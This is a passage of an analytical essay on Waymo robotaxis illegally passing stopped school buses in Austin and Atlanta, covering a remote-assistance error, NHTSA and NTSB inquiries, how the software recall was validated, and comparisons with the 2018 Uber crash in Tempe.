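Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. on school days. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked in an email whether Waymo had done so or planned to, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Atlanta's district later asked for a similar restriction.

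Waymo refused to stop service in Austin at those times. It believed its software updates were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By 1 December, Austin had recorded the company's 20th citation of the school year, the district told CBS News (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*).

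The restriction would have removed more than eight hours of service a day, including when many passengers want to get to work. The district would have borne little of this burden, so Waymo had some reason to object. But the district wanted the pause to last only until Waymo had finished its updates and could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Since violations continued, the district seems to have had the better case. Routing the cars away from bus stops at those hours might have protected the children with less disruption to passengers.

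### The remote assistant's wrong answer

An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, almost two months after Waymo finished installing the repair, had a different cause. At 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on a wide road with no median, flashed its lights and extended both stop arms. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs the incident from video.

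An unoccupied Waymo coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed before the agent answered "No". The Waymo then drove on while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

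The car's first decision was correct, and it was right to be cautious and ask for help, but a human then gave it false information. A track test of the driving policy alone would have missed this fault, because the policy may have behaved as its designers intended.

The case also suggests that a system may not be under proper control even when its decisions can be traced to a human. Investigators can trace this decision to one agent, but the agent may have had a poor image, too little time or a confusingly worded question. The preliminary report doesn't describe what the agent could see.

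Waymo could test its remote assistance by mixing recordings with known answers into the agents' normal work. If agents wrongly answered "No" for one in 500 active school buses, and were asked about 1,000 active buses a week, they would send about two cars a week past buses that were still loading. Asking a second agent would reduce the rate to one in 250,000 if their mistakes were independent, but both could misread the same blurred image. Since a wrong "Yes" causes only a short delay, the car should probably stay put unless there is very strong evidence that the bus has finished.

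The other five vehicles show that ordinary driving is a low standard. Blad cites a survey-based estimate that American drivers illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year. So even if Waymo was right to claim in December that its updates had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, parents may not find that very reassuring.

### Whether the repair worked

Blad reports that Austin had documented 23 violations and Atlanta nine by late January 2026. On 19 December, a Waymo drove through the opposing lane while a child was preparing to cross to a waiting bus.

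On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened RQ26006, a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether a recall had solved the problem. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), from the blog Bot Mutiny, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the repair. It also notes that the total count is hidden and that opening a query is not a finding against the company.

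Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

Most of the incidents came after the repair partly because that period was longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished the repair, and schools were open for roughly nine months between then and the query. If there had been ten incidents a month before the repair and three a month afterwards, 20 would have come before it and 27 after it, even though the repair had cut the monthly rate by 70%. Even so, a repair that left 30% of the violations would be a poor result for children getting on and off buses.

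Waymo received no citations in the school months between the end of March and early November 2026. Chance can't explain this, because Austin alone recorded 20 citations in about three and a half months in 2025, and at that rate Waymo would have received more than 20. Its cars may have improved or met fewer buses, or the police may have stopped issuing citations for some violations.

The majority NHTSA reported and Waymo's reply would be consistent if most of the later incidents happened before April. That would mean the recall repair was inadequate but later changes worked. NHTSA could check this by publishing monthly incident counts.

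The recall report says that Waymo installed the repair after "successful validation" but doesn't describe the tests. Waymo's safety committee decided on the update on 30 October, and the first cars received it on 5 November. Moving quickly was sensible because cars with the old software were driving past buses, but six days of driving was too little to show that violations had become rare.

Waymo says its cars encounter thousands of school buses a week. Suppose 2,000 of them are stopped with their signals on. By the rule for clean records in the previous section, after three weeks without a violation the cars could still be failing as often as once in 2,000 encounters, or about once a week. Waymo's actual record for those weeks included violations.

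The validation's main weakness is probably that it addressed only one cause. Waymo attributed 12 citations to the cars moving to get out of the way, but Austin alone had issued 20 by 1 December. Atlanta's first incident was in May, months before the release that introduced the fault. Some violations must therefore have had other causes, and a test that replayed only the 12 cited cases could not have shown whether the update addressed those causes. Waymo says the update included other improvements to behaviour around school buses, but gives no details.

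In a better validation, the tester would first reproduce the recorded failures with the old software and check that the new software keeps the car stopped until the bus retracts its arm. The tester would then vary the direction of approach, the number of lanes, and the traffic around the bus, and would include the remote assistants. After installing the new software, Waymo should count every violation, whatever its cause, and report the number per stopped bus encountered for each software version. NHTSA has asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each car has met, so the agency may be able to calculate this rate. Waymo and the school districts should have agreed in advance what rate would count as a successful repair.

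### From a finished investigation to the open ones

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but the software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it did so, it discarded her earlier movements when predicting her path, so it was slow to recognise that she was crossing.

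Without the car's internal records, its failure to brake in time would have looked like a failure to detect her. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists issues beyond the software that investigators examined, including Uber's supervision of the safety driver, its safety culture, and state and federal policies on testing. Testing the car's driving policy alone would not have covered all of these.

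The inquiries into Waymo have not yet produced such an account. NHTSA closed PE25013 and replaced it with the recall query. Its inquiries into Santa Monica and the recall were still open around the end of November 2026, according to the Albanian news report *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (Albeu, 2026).

| Inquiry | Subject | Latest known status, December 2026 |
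|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, PE26001 | Collision in Santa Monica | Open |
| NTSB, Santa Monica | Collision in Santa Monica | Open in September, preliminary report only |
| NHTSA, PE25013 | Passing stopped school buses | Closed in favour of RQ26006 |
| NHTSA, RQ26006 | Whether the repair worked | Open |
| NTSB, Austin | Passing stopped school buses | Open in September, preliminary report only |

There are also very few such cases. In April 2026, the NTSB listed four investigations into automated driving systems. It had finished two, on Tempe and a low-speed shuttle crash in Las Vegas, and the two about Waymo were still open. Only the Santa Monica case involves a car hitting a child. Four investigations can reveal faults that nobody had thought to test for, such as an agent's wrong answer, but they can't show how common those faults are.

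The way cases come to light also biases the evidence. Austin has many documented violations partly because its buses carry cameras that automatically record passing cars. The Los Angeles school district told Blad that it had no documented incidents. Waymo's cars may have behaved better there, or nobody may have recorded their violations.

Investigators could reduce this bias by also requesting data from uneventful trips. In Santa Monica, for example, NHTSA could obtain the actual and target speeds of all the Waymos that passed the same school at drop-off time in the weeks before the collision. If the cars usually passed at 17 mph whether or not children were around, that would be much better evidence about how they adjust their speed near children than a single crash.
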